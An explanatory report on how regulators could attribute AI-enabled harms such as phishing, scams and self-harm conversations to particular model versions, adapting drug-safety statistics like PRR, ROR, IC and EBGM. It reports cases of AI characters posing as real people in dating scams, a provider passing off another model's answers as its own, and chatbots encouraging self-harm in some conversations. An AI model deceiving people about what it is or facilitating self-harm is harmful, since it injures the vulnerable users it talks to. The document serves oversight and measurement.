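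Logs can be misleading when access to a model is resold or stolen. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude, through resellers and rotating accounts, to run more than 20 dating apps whose AI characters posed as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The account details pointed to the resellers' network, and the instructions given to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app. In a separate case, a criminal used a stolen access key for about three weeks, during which the logs would have pointed to the key's legitimate owner.

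The dating apps also used models from several companies. Claude wrote the characters' messages, a smaller model from another provider suggested replies for human workers to send, and a third model edited pictures. If analysts count each victim under all three models, the models' totals will add up to three times the real number of victims. The case definition needs a rule for this, such as attributing each victim to the model that wrote the messages the victim read.

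Some users don't know which model they are using. Anthropic says that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed customers Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. It accuses DeepSeek of doing the same to some of its customers. Both companies compete with Anthropic, so Anthropic isn't a neutral source. But if its claims are true, a fraudster could honestly confess to using Kimi for a scam email that Claude wrote.

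### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean the extra harm someone causes with AI compared with what they would have caused without it, and tries to judge it by speed, scale and depth. This is the right comparison, but it's hard to make.

The dating apps show why. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or roughly 169,000 a day. If one person can send 1,000 short messages a day, the studio would have needed about 170 workers to send as many. A large scam compound could supply them, so the scam was possible without AI, though it would have taken far more labour. Without Claude, the studio might have hired those workers, run a smaller scam or used another company's model, and the number of extra victims depends on which it would have done.

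Analysts usually can't tell whether a particular victim would have been harmed without the model. It helps to know whether the same gang ran the same scam before the model came out, and whether it continued after the provider banned it. But a gang that continued may have been less efficient, and analysts can't tell from the ban which victims it would have missed without the model. They should leave this question out of individual records and answer it for the whole group, by comparing harm with and without the model.

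### How drug assessors grade a single case

Drug assessors face the same difficulty, because patients also fall ill for reasons unrelated to their medicine. Two of their best-known tools are the 1981 Naranjo scale and the categories of the World Health Organization-Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC) system.

On the Naranjo scale, an assessor answers ten questions and adds up the points. An unknown answer scores zero.

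| Question | Yes | No | Counterpart for AI phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Earlier proven cases with the model |
| Did it begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | The fraudster used the model before sending the email |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped? | +1 | 0 | Weak: a banned gang can switch models |
| Did it return when the patient restarted? | +2 | −1 | None in practice |
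| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | Another model or a human writer, almost always |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | None |
| Was the drug in the blood at a toxic level? | +1 | 0 | Loosely, the email is in the provider's logs |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | Only for groups, not one case |
| Has the patient reacted this way before? | +1 | 0 | Loosely, earlier fraud by the same gang with the model |
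| Is there objective evidence of the reaction? | +1 | 0 | Bank records of the loss |

A total of nine or more means "definite", five to eight "probable", one to four "possible", and zero or less "doubtful".

The scale can put near-certain and almost worthless evidence about the model in the same category. A phishing case scores 1 + 2 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, or "possible", if the provider's logs contain the email word for word, the bank confirms the loss, and earlier conclusive cases exist, but nothing is known about the gang's past. A case in which the victim only guesses that the model wrote the email, and the timing and logs are unknown, scores 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which is also "possible".

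Assessors using the WHO-UMC system choose a category instead of adding up points. The categories are certain, probable, possible and unlikely, plus two for reports that lack information. "Certain" requires plausible timing, a plausible response to stopping the drug, and no other illness or drug that could explain the event. If the timing fits but something else could also explain the event, the case is "possible". Even a phishing case with perfect logs would usually be rated "possible", because another model could have written the email.

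Both tools assess together whether the product was present and whether it caused the harm. That works for drugs because the reporter usually knows what the patient took. For AI, it would be better to grade the model's involvement separately. For example, involvement could be "confirmed" when logs or a seized device contain the message and identify the version, "probable" when logs show the same user writing similar messages at the time, and "suspected" when the only evidence is a detector result or a victim's belief.

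Assessors would still disagree. *Trust but Verify*, by Ball, Talal and colleagues, describes an FDA study in which three experts graded drug reports on a five-point scale from certain to unassessable. Even after the researchers merged the five grades into two, all three experts agreed on only 61% of reports. Ball and colleagues add that nobody has fully set out the reasoning behind these judgements as an algorithm. People assessing AI incidents will have less experience and worse records, so they will probably not do better at first.

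### Correcting for wrong classifications

Analysts can correct for a detector's errors if they know how often it makes them. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written emails that it flags, and specificity is the share of human-written emails that it correctly leaves alone. If the true AI share is s, the flagged share is

flagged share = s × sensitivity + (1 − s) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is the correct flags and the second is the false alarms. Solving for s gives

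**corrected share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 30% of a batch of 1,000 emails as written by AI. The corrected AI-written share is (0.30 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.29 / 0.79, or 36.7%. That is 367 emails, of which the detector catches about 294. It also wrongly flags about six of the 633 emails written by people.

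The corrected share depends heavily on the detector's specificity. If specificity is really 90%, the same 30% gives a corrected share of 28.6%. The problem is worse when AI emails are rare. If the detector flags 3% of emails and its specificity is 97%, the corrected share is zero, because false alarms alone would produce that many flags.

A detector developed before a new model version is released may miss more of that version's emails. Suppose the true share stays at 36.7% but sensitivity drops from 80% to 60% when the new version comes out. The detector then flags 22.7% of emails. An analyst who still assumes 80% sensitivity will get a corrected share of 27.4% and conclude that AI phishing fell after the release. To avoid this, analysts need to retest the detector on text from each new version before using it to study that version.

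Mistakes about the version usually dilute a real difference. Suppose 1,000 phishing emails from the old version produce ten victims and 1,000 from the new version produce 20, so the new version's emails are twice as harmful. An analyst credits 1,000 emails to the new version, but 30% of them came from the old one. The 700 genuine ones produce 14 victims and the other 300 produce three. That makes 17 victims against ten, so a true doubling looks like a 1.7-fold rise. In general,

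**apparent ratio = 1 + (1 − share wrongly credited) × (true ratio − 1)**

If the analyst also misattributes 30% of the old version's batch, the old version appears to have 13 victims per 1,000, and the apparent rise shrinks to 1.3-fold (17 / 13).

Dilution can hide a harmful model, but it can't create a false alarm if emails that claimed victims are no more likely than others to be attributed to the wrong version. In that case, the apparent ratio stays at one when the true ratio is one. After a well-publicised release, however, investigators may be more likely to misattribute the emails that claimed victims. Suppose the two versions are equally harmful, with ten victims per 1,000 emails each, and investigators wrongly blame the new version for three of the old version's victims. The new version then appears to have 13 victims and the old one seven, so the new one looks almost twice as harmful.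 Investigators can guard against this by having someone who doesn't know whether an email claimed a victim decide which version wrote it.

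## Estimating how much a model is used

After linking cases to a particular version of a model, investigators can't compare it with other versions until they know how much people used it. Providers hold most of the usage records, but analysts first have to decide what to count.

### Which denominator fits which harm

A good denominator counts the occasions on which the harm could have happened. In Santoro's example of hospital AI, an analyst could count every output the system produces, every decision a clinician makes with its help, or every patient visit during which it runs. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs that nobody reads, so counting outputs gives a much lower rate of harm than counting visits for the same injured patients.

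| Harm | Denominator that fits | Tempting substitute | Problem with the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car crashes | Miles driven autonomously | Cars in service | Each car may drive more each year |
| Chatbot encourages self-harm | Conversations in which users mention suicidal thoughts | All users | Grows when students arrive to do homework |
| Software rejects job applicants unfairly | Applicants screened | Companies using the software | One company may screen ten people or a million |
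| Phishing emails become more convincing | AI-written phishing emails delivered | All adults | Hardly changes, whatever the fraudsters do |
| Model helps fraudsters more readily | Fraudsters' requests to the model | All requests to the model | Fraud is a tiny share of the total |

The rate of the same problem can differ depending on whether it is measured per user or per message. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, even counting implicit ones.

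Fraudsters' use is especially hard to see in ordinary usage figures. Suppose a model receives a billion messages a day, a million of them from fraudsters. If the fraudsters triple their use, the total rises by 0.2%, which is probably less than the usual change from one day to the next. Growth in ordinary use can also mislead. If it triples and fraud stays the same, harm per message falls by about two-thirds, which could be mistaken for the model becoming safer.

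### Where usage figures come from

| Source | What it measures | Main errors | Shows the version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' disclosures | Users, messages, or tokens (the word fragments a model processes) | The company chooses what to publish and can change its definitions | Rarely |
| Web traffic | Visits to a chatbot's site | Misses phone apps and other companies' products built on the model | No |
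| Surveys | People who say they use a chatbot | Faulty memory; people often don't know which model they used | No |
| Downloads of open-weight models | Copies of the file fetched | Software downloads the same file repeatedly; one copy can write nothing or millions of emails | Yes, but not how much anyone used it |

Developers' disclosures are the best of these sources for most purposes, because only the developer sees the conversations. Surveys can show what people use chatbots for, but only if the sample resembles the population. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people who had used AI for emotional support. Over half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 95% had received a mental-health diagnosis at some point. This sample is suitable for studying bad experiences, but not for estimating how many chatbot users are at risk.

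Estimating national mileage takes some guesswork even for self-driving cars, which have the best usage data in AI. In April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues used an industry association's mileage figures to estimate that American self-driving cars covered 78 million miles in 2024 and 156 million in 2025. Reported incidents rose from 526 to 975, so the rate per mile fell by about 7%. A later version of the paper instead used mileage milestones that Waymo had announced and estimates of Waymo's market share. By that estimate, mileage rose 3.3-fold and the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles, a drop of more than 40%. A regulator deciding whether safeguards were working would interpret a 7% drop very differently from one of more than 40%.

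### A worked case on chatbots and self-harm

Most AI harms have no measure of use equivalent to mileage, and Mengesha and colleagues have to estimate both the harm and the exposure from partial sources. In their example of Americans who turn to chatbots about suicidal thoughts, they estimate that 2.4 million of 4 million such conversations in 2024 included a harmful response, as did 4 million of 12 million in 2025.

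Harmful conversations therefore grew 1.67-fold while exposure tripled, and dividing one by the other gives the change in harm per exposure:

(4 / 2.4) / (12 / 4) = 1.67 / 3 = 0.56

The rate fell from 60% to 33%, or to a little over half its earlier value. (The paper prints this division upside down, as 3/1.7, which would make the chatbots look more dangerous. Its answer of 0.55 is about right.)

The team then sorts each case by the direction of the two trends.

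| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Act urgently: expand monitoring, look for causes, consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep watching in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people still exposed and find out why they fare worse |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue whatever is working |

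The self-harm case is classified as "mitigating", even though there were 1.6 million more harmful conversations. The paper warns against using the categories as a ranking, because a concentrating harm that is already common may deserve more attention than a rare escalating one.

The estimates are rough, so the team also calculates how likely each category is. It gives the harm figures an uncertainty factor of 2, meaning the true number could plausibly be half or double the estimate, and the exposure figures a factor of 1.5. The resulting probabilities are 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

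Small errors can change the category. If there were really 1.7 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 5.7 million in 2025, both well within a factor of two, the rate would have risen from 43% to 48%. To see how the percentages arise, we can treat each factor as a 95% range on a logarithmic scale and assume that the errors are independent, which gives about an 84% chance that the rate fell and a 16% chance that it rose. Mengesha and colleagues also apply an adjustment for "directional confidence", which moves probability into the unclassifiable category when the direction of a trend is in doubt. Most of the 31.6% comes from this adjustment, so that figure mainly reflects how cautious they chose to be.

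More fundamentally, the finding that chatbots became safer per conversation depends entirely on the failure rates the team assumed. It got its 2024 harm figure of 2.4 million by assuming that chatbots failed in 60% of the 4 million conversations. For 2025 it also used failure rates of 20% and 8%, which brought the average down to a third. Dividing these harm figures by the number of conversations just gives back the assumed rates.

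The percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use. The lower two are close to the failure rates of 23% and 9% that successive versions of GPT-5 had in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for those tests and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". It separately estimates that an October 2025 update cut failures in real conversations about self-harm by 65% compared with the August version of GPT-5, which supports the direction of the trend. But if conversations were spread evenly over the year and nothing else changed, a 65% cut in the last quarter would lower the year's average by only 16%, not 44%.

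The April draft, *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories*, reached the opposite conclusion on nearly the same question. It measured exposure by the number of people who used chatbots for emotional support, which it estimated at 64 million in 2024 and 88 million in 2025. It had no survey on emotional support, so it based these estimates on the shares of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they used ChatGPT to learn new things or for entertainment. It measured harm using news reports in the OECD monitor, where the number of people affected rose from between 9 and 17 to between 100,000 and a million. The draft classified the case as escalating because exposure rose by about 40% while reported harm rose several thousand-fold.

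The later approach is better because its denominator is much closer to the number of occasions when harm could occur. But the reversal suggests that a regulator should calculate rates with at least two defensible denominators and distrust the results for any category where they differ.

### Whether one company's figures hold for the others

The self-harm case applies OpenAI's figures to chatbots in general. The available tests suggest that this is unsafe.

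| Who ran the test | Model | Share of responses or conversations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5, before and after the October 2025 update | 23%, then 9% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | 44%, 22%, 14% |
| Outside researchers | Claude Sonnet 5 | 8–12% |
| Outside researchers | GPT-5.5 | 10–23% |

The last two rows come from *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), which used a language model to play users in crisis, such as a suicidal teenage girl, and counted seriously harmful conversations. The rows can't be compared with each other because each team wrote its own scenarios and definition of failure. Anthropic, for example, also penalizes a model for refusing too readily. Within a row, though, the tests were the same. Anthropic's failure rate fell by two-thirds between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, a difference that a single figure for all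 chatbots, or even for all Claude models, would hide.

Small providers can account for much of the harm even if they handle few of the conversations. Suppose one large company handles 80% of sensitive conversations and fails in 9% of them, while small providers handle the other 20% and fail in 40% of those. The average failure rate is 15.2%, and the small providers account for more than half of the harmful conversations. An analyst who applied the large company's 9% rate to every provider would miss about 40% of the harmful conversations.

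Real conversations are a useful check on the tests. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) identified 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. The failure rate is therefore about 10% if only encouragement or facilitation counts, and about 44% if failing to discourage self-harm or point to outside help also counts. Neither rate should be used directly in a national estimate, because the sample is small and conversations that spiralled into delusion are probably worse than average.

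Companies also differ over which conversations they count in the denominator. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real mental-health conversations with AI, distinguishes a current wish to be dead from an active crisis and does not flag past self-harm that the user is managing. A company that flags every mention of death will count more conversations and probably report a lower failure rate.

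### Why deliberate misuse defeats the method

Mengesha and colleagues could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on financial firms or deepfake scams. For cyberattacks, they wanted to know how many of the large firms attacked with AI suffered a data breach. In Verizon's records, confirmed breaches made up 87% of security incidents at large financial firms in the first year and 96% in the second. Attackers almost certainly succeed less often than that, but firms tend to handle failed attacks internally, so those attacks never reach Verizon and the total number is unknown. Verizon's data also don't show how much AI contributed to each attack.

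The team did classify voice-cloning fraud as escalating, but only with a weak denominator. It suggests estimating the population vulnerable to this fraud by combining census data with surveys of how many people encounter scams. That population hardly changes from year to year, so any increase in victims will look like an increase in harm per exposure, whether criminals have better voice clones or are just making more calls. The April draft treated deepfake investment scams the same way before the team decided it could not classify them.

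Better usage data would solve only part of the problem. Dividing incidents by exposure makes sense for accidents because they tend to rise with use, but a fraudster decides how many people to attack, which model to use and what to do when a safeguard blocks a request. A safeguard therefore changes which users are counted in the denominator.

Suppose 1,000 unskilled fraudsters use a model and defraud one person each, while 100 skilled ones defraud ten each. That makes 2,000 victims, or 1.8 per fraudster. The provider then tightens its safeguards, and the unskilled fraudsters give up while the skilled ones carry on. Now there are 1,000 victims, or ten per fraudster. Exposure has fallen and harm per exposure has risen more than fivefold, so the case is "concentrating". A regulator who concluded that the model was getting more dangerous would penalise a provider that had halved the number of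 victims.

The closest thing to a count of attackers is the number that providers catch. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Verizon's 2026 report used Anthropic's data on 793 confirmed "threat actors" between March 2025 and February 2026, who sought help with a median of about 15 different attack techniques. The data give some information about what attackers do with a model, but the number of attackers caught is a poor denominator because it rises when a provider looks harder.

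### An index for the whole industry

Insurers also need to know whether AI is becoming riskier per unit of use. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) built an index of incidents and an index of usage, and set both to 1 in 2023.

The incident index averages four series: generative AI entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and two company series, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, which each combine measures such as banned accounts, content removals and reports of child abuse material. The usage index averages Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed across the industry, and companies' spending on access to models, which counts double. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use were 19.6% of their 2023 level.

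The team checked whether this depended on its choice of data by removing one or two series at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations. It did not fall when only the companies' own disclosures were left in the incident index, which the team attributes to missing data for 2023.

This check shows that no single series drives the result, but it can't detect a bias that most of the series share. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting in the AI Incident Database is growing as AI failures become routine news, which would make the ratio fall even if AI were no safer. They note that companies' figures depend on how hard the companies look for violations and include harms they prevented, and that lawsuits partly reflect what lawyers think they can win. On the usage side, newer "reasoning" models use many more tokens for each answer, and Google's token count includes AI in ordinary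 searches. Both increase measured use without adding many opportunities for harm. Trout and colleagues consider their incident index weaker than their usage index and describe their conclusion as directional.

The most like-for-like comparison shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%. That period is a year shorter, but the numerator and denominator at least come from the same company. A regulator could not use either index to investigate a particular release, because neither separates one model from another.

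### What usage data a regulator should demand

A regulator investigating one model needs usage figures for each version, broken down by month and country. The provider would have to supply most of the data described below.

| Data for each version | Reason for asking |
|---|---|
| Dates of release and withdrawal, and share of traffic each day | Old and new versions often run side by side |
| Conversations, messages and active accounts | Different harms need different denominators |
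| Split between the provider's own app, direct access for developers, and resellers | Fraudsters may avoid the app |
| Number of conversations flagged for each kind of harm, with the detector's error rates | Raw flags include false alarms |
| Accounts banned for fraud, messages they sent before the ban, and how the provider found them | The nearest available measure of fraudulent use |
| Old and new detection methods applied to the same sample | Otherwise a new detector looks like a change in behaviour |

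Daily traffic shares matter most just after a release. Suppose a model handles 30 million conversations in March, and a new version replaces the old one on the 21st and handles 10 million of them. Ten harms from the new version would be a rate of one per million conversations. An analyst who divides by the whole month's traffic will get a third of that rate and conclude that the release was safer than it was.

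OpenAI says that its tools for measuring sensitive conversations change over time, so later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. The last row of the table addresses this problem. Running the old and new detectors on the same few weeks of conversations would show how much of a change in the figures came from the new detector.

For fraud, the regulator should also ask for an audit of a random sample of conversations, because counts of banned accounts leave out the fraudsters the provider didn't catch. The sample has to be large. If one conversation in 10,000 involves phishing, a sample of 10,000 will contain about one case, while a sample of a million will contain about 100, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. Sampling on this scale is feasible. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 to study how people ask for personal guidance,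 and in the same work compared the behaviour of Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Classifying conversations by purpose is difficult. In a million conversations that include 100 phishing attempts, a detector that catches 80% of phishing and wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 1,000 would flag 80 real cases and about 1,000 innocent ones. Human reviewers would need to check the flagged conversations, and a sample of the others to see what the detector missed. Reviewers also can't always tell a fraudster's request from a marketing company's, so even a good audit gives a lower limit on fraudulent use.

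Existing law requires much less. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. These referrals are for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). But operators don't have to report the number of users or the model version. An operator could double its count just by making its detector more sensitive, and a regulator comparing two companies couldn't tell whether one had more referrals because its chatbot was more dangerous or because more people used it.

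Cloud companies that host open-weight models can report how much customers use them, but nobody has these figures for private copies. Download counts can't substitute for usage figures, so the regulator should record the use of private copies as unknown.

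## Screening reports for models that stand out

Where usage figures are missing, a regulator can use disproportionality analysis, a method drug regulators use to compare the share of each drug's reports that describe a particular side effect. If phishing makes up 20% of the reports about one model and 10% of the reports about all the others, that model stands out, however many people use it. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) dates the idea to the 1970s and its routine use to the late 1990s.

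### The two-by-two table

The calculation needs four counts. These are invented.

| | Phishing reports | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| All other models | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Total | 260 | 2,040 | 2,300 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides phishing's share of model A's reports by its share of the other models' reports:

**PRR = (60 / 300) / (200 / 2,000) = 20% / 10% = 2.0**

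The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, dividing phishing reports by non-phishing reports in each row:

**ROR = (60 / 240) / (200 / 1,800) = 2.25**

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) and the reporting odds ratio (ROR) are nearly equal when the harm is a small share of all reports. This is usually true for drugs, because reviewers sort reactions into thousands of medical terms. AI databases use far fewer categories, so the gap can be large. If phishing made up 80% of model A's reports and 40% of the others', the PRR would be 2 and the ROR would be 6. With the others at 40%, the PRR couldn't go above 2.5, because model A's share can't exceed 100%.

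Exposure drops out of the calculation because model A's phishing reports and its other reports come from the same pool of use. Dividing one by the other removes it, along with anything that raises all reports about model A equally, such as a famous name. Dividing by the same figure for the other models removes anything that affects phishing reports about every model equally, such as a new fraud hotline. If nothing else interferes, this remains:

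**ROR = (A's phishing rate / other models' phishing rate) / (A's rate of other harms / other models' rate of other harms)**

An ROR of 2.25 could mean that a model leads to phishing 2.25 times as often per use as its rivals and causes other harms at the same rate as they do. It could also mean that the model is average for phishing but causes other harms less than half as often per use. A model that causes every kind of harm five times as often per use as its rivals has an ROR of 1, so it doesn't stand out.

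Publicity about phishing with model A in particular doesn't cancel either, which is a large enough problem to need its own checks.

Researchers disagree about whether these ratios measure risk. Rothman, Lanes and Sacks (2004), in *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio*, prefer the ROR because it lets analysts treat the database as a case-control study, a design that compares people who have a disease with people who don't. If the "other" reports concern harms that the product doesn't affect, the ROR estimates how much the product multiplies the risk. Fusaroli and colleagues reply, in effect, that this condition rarely holds, and that a disproportionality figure is not a relative risk even after careful adjustment. The European Medicines Agency takes a middle position, noting in its *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2017) that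 these ratios correlate with the relative risks found in proper studies. For AI the stricter view seems safer, because a new model usually changes in many ways at once and may affect every kind of harm.

### Guarding against small counts

A ratio of 2 based on 60 reports means more than a ratio of 2 based on two. Analysts therefore compare the actual count with the count they would expect if model and harm had nothing to do with each other. Phishing makes up 260 of the 2,300 reports, and model A has 300 reports, so the expected count is

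300 × 260 / 2,300 = 33.9

The chi-squared statistic measures how far the whole table departs from the expected counts. For each of the four cells, the analyst squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds up the four results. The total here is about 26. Chance alone would produce a total that high in fewer than one in a million tables.

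Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, set minimum criteria that many analysts still use: at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared of at least 4. Another common rule replaces the last two conditions with a requirement that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, be above 1.

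Neither rule is strict enough for very small counts. If a little-used model has 50 reports in a database where 1% of reports concern voice-cloning fraud, its expected count of such reports is 0.5. If the actual count is three, the ratio of actual to expected is 6 and the chi-squared is over 12, so the model is a signal under both rules.

**Shrinkage** deals with this by pulling estimates based on few reports towards "no difference". The information component (IC) does it with one small change to the ratio. In the version now in common use, found for instance in *Cardiovascular Toxicities of Ibrutinib*, a study of a cancer drug, analysts add half a report to both counts and take the logarithm to base 2:

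**IC = log₂[(actual + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]**

An IC of 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many and 2 means four times as many. For model A the IC is log₂(60.5 / 34.4), or 0.81. For the little-used model, the raw ratio of 6 shrinks to 3.5 / 1.0 = 3.5. With 300 reports against 50 expected, the same raw ratio would shrink only to 5.95, because adding half a report to each count hardly changes numbers that large.

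The added half also affects how uncertain the estimate is. The true ratio follows a gamma distribution, which covers only positive values, with shape (actual + 0.5) and rate (expected + 0.5). The usual rule flags a product-harm pair as a signal if the lower limit of the IC, taken from the 2.5th percentile of that distribution, is above 0. With three reports against 0.5 expected, the lower limit is −0.24, so there is no signal. Under this rule, one or two reports are never enough, however small the expected count, and three are enough only if the expected count is below about 0.34.

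The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) is more elaborate because the database determines the amount of shrinkage. *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (William DuMouchel, 1999) describes the method for a table with millions of cells, most containing zero reports or one. The analyst first fits a curve to the ratios of actual to expected counts across all pairs of product and harm. If most ratios are close to 1, a single high ratio is probably due to chance and shrinks a lot. If the ratios vary widely, it shrinks less.

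Three reports against 0.5 expected would give an EBGM of about 3.0 in a database with widely scattered ratios, but only 1.2 in one where the ratios cluster tightly around 1. These figures use a single gamma curve, a simplification of DuMouchel's method, which blends two. *Data Mining at FDA*, by Duggirala, Tonning and colleagues, gives an extreme example from the agency's data, in which a raw ratio of 10,000 based on a single report shrinks to nearly 1.

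According to *Hypersensitivity reactions to anticancer agents*, British regulators use the PRR, the Dutch centre uses the ROR, the World Health Organization (WHO) uses the IC and the FDA uses the EBGM. These measures give this result for model A.

| Measure | Model A | Usual threshold | Signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | 2.0 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.6) | At least 2, with chi-squared of at least 4 and three reports | Yes, barely |
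| ROR | 2.25 (1.6 to 3.1) | Lower end above 1, with three reports | Yes |
| IC | 0.81 (lower limit 0.43) | Lower limit above 0 | Yes |
| EBGM | Needs the whole database | Lower limit above 2 | Almost certainly not |

The EBGM would not flag model A because it starts from the actual count divided by the expected count, 60 / 33.9, or 1.77. This ratio is lower than the PRR because the expected count includes model A's own reports. Starting from 1.77, the EBGM's lower limit cannot exceed 2, even though chance clearly does not explain the excess.

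So the threshold matters more than the formula, as the European Medicines Agency also concluded from comparisons of the methods. Its guideline recommends setting the threshold on the lower limit and, if there are too many false alarms, requiring more reports instead of a higher ratio, because a higher ratio would exclude real harms that a product makes only moderately more common.

Some researchers run all four measures and accept a signal only if it passes the threshold on every one, as in *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists*, a 2026 study of heart and blood-pressure drugs. All four measures are calculated from the same reports, so passing all of them is not independent confirmation. In practice, this rule amounts to using the strictest threshold.

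Software isn't an obstacle, because Canida and Ihrie (2017) published free code for DuMouchel's method in *openEBGM*, and the other three measures can be calculated in a spreadsheet.

### How well the method found real drug risks

Evans and colleagues tried their criteria on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in Britain. They found 481 signals from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% probably came from the illness being treated, and 17%, or about 80, needed further work. The high share of known reactions is reassuring evidence that the method picked up real effects, but it doesn't show how many the method missed.

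Bate, Lindquist and Edwards (1998) introduced the IC in *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation*, when the WHO's database held nearly two million reports. They ran it on one quarter's update, and 1,004 drug-reaction pairs passed the threshold. Of these, 307 were potentially serious, 53 of the serious pairs involved new drugs, and 12 of those 53 were missing from the standard reference works, which left the expert panel 12 unfamiliar pairs to review. Looking back, they also found that the method would have picked up early the link between coughing and captopril, a blood-pressure drug.

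Routine screening later picked up signals of glaucoma from topiramate, an epilepsy drug, and of withdrawal symptoms in newborns whose mothers had taken common antidepressants. According to *Bayesian confidence propagation neural network* (2007), it did so before either link was established.

The most informative test of whether screening beat the regulators' other methods is the European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), led by Yolanda Alvarez. Her team listed the side effects that regulators had added to the official information for 191 products between September 2003 and March 2007. Of 532 additions, 405 were medically important. The team then used the EU's reports to work out when each of the 405 would first have been a signal, under a rule that required three reports and a lower limit for the PRR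 above 1.

| Result | Side effects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics would have found it earlier | 217 | 54% |
| Statistics would have found it later | 79 | 20% |
| Statistics did not find it in the study period | 109 | 27% |

In the 217 cases where screening came first, it led by an average of 2.45 years. Somebody would have had to evaluate 1,561 signals to get those early detections, or 7.2 for each one. The team recommended adding screening to the other methods rather than replacing them with it.

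That is a good result for a calculation with four numbers. It may understate how well the method works, because the benchmark contained only side effects that regulators had already accepted, so a correct signal that everyone else had missed would have counted as a false alarm. On the other hand, some early reports may have come from doctors who already suspected the link, which would make the method look better than it is.

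Screening methods were also reasonably accurate when tested on American reports against a separate benchmark of drug effects, although some kinds of harm were much easier to detect than others. Methods that corrected for confounding and masking, both explained below, did better.

None of this shows how well the method would work on AI reports. The European Medicines Agency advises every organisation to test its screening on its own database, since performance differs even between drug databases. Testing it on AI reports would require a list of harms already traced to particular models, which will be hard to compile while harms are so difficult to attribute.

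### When one model hides another

Everything in the table depends on the "all other models" row, and a single product can dominate that row.

Suppose one of the other models, B, accounts for 150 of their 200 phishing reports and 500 of their 2,000 total reports. Excluding B leaves 50 phishing reports among 1,500, or 3.3%. Model A's PRR then rises from 2 to 6, even though the reports about A haven't changed and its phishing share is still 20%.

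This is **masking**, and it most affects models that are neither the worst nor the best. Model C, also among the others, has 12 phishing reports out of 150, or 8%. Phishing makes up 11.5% of reports in the rest of the database, so C's PRR is 0.7 and it doesn't stand out. Once the analyst removes A and B, the share among the remaining models is 2.8%, and C meets all of Evans's criteria, with a PRR of 2.8 and a chi-squared of about 11.

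Fusaroli and colleagues found a real example in the WHO database. Venlafaxine is an antidepressant that can cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue. By 2003 the database held 15 such reports, against 23 expected, so the drug looked safer than average. But cholesterol-lowering statins are a well-known cause of rhabdomyolysis and account for 43% of all reports of it today. After the team removed the statin reports, the 2003 figures became 14 against 6 expected. The ordinary analysis, which kept the statin reports, didn't produce a signal until 2010.

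The opposite error, background dilution, occurs when the database takes in a large batch of reports that involve neither the product nor the harm. These reports lower the expected count, which makes everything else look more suspicious.

Removing a competitor from the comparison is a judgement, and an analyst who removes enough of them can make almost any model look bad. It's sensible to publish the ratio both with and without the dominant product. Phishing will nearly always have a dominant product, because fraudsters copy each other's tools.

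### Which reports to compare with

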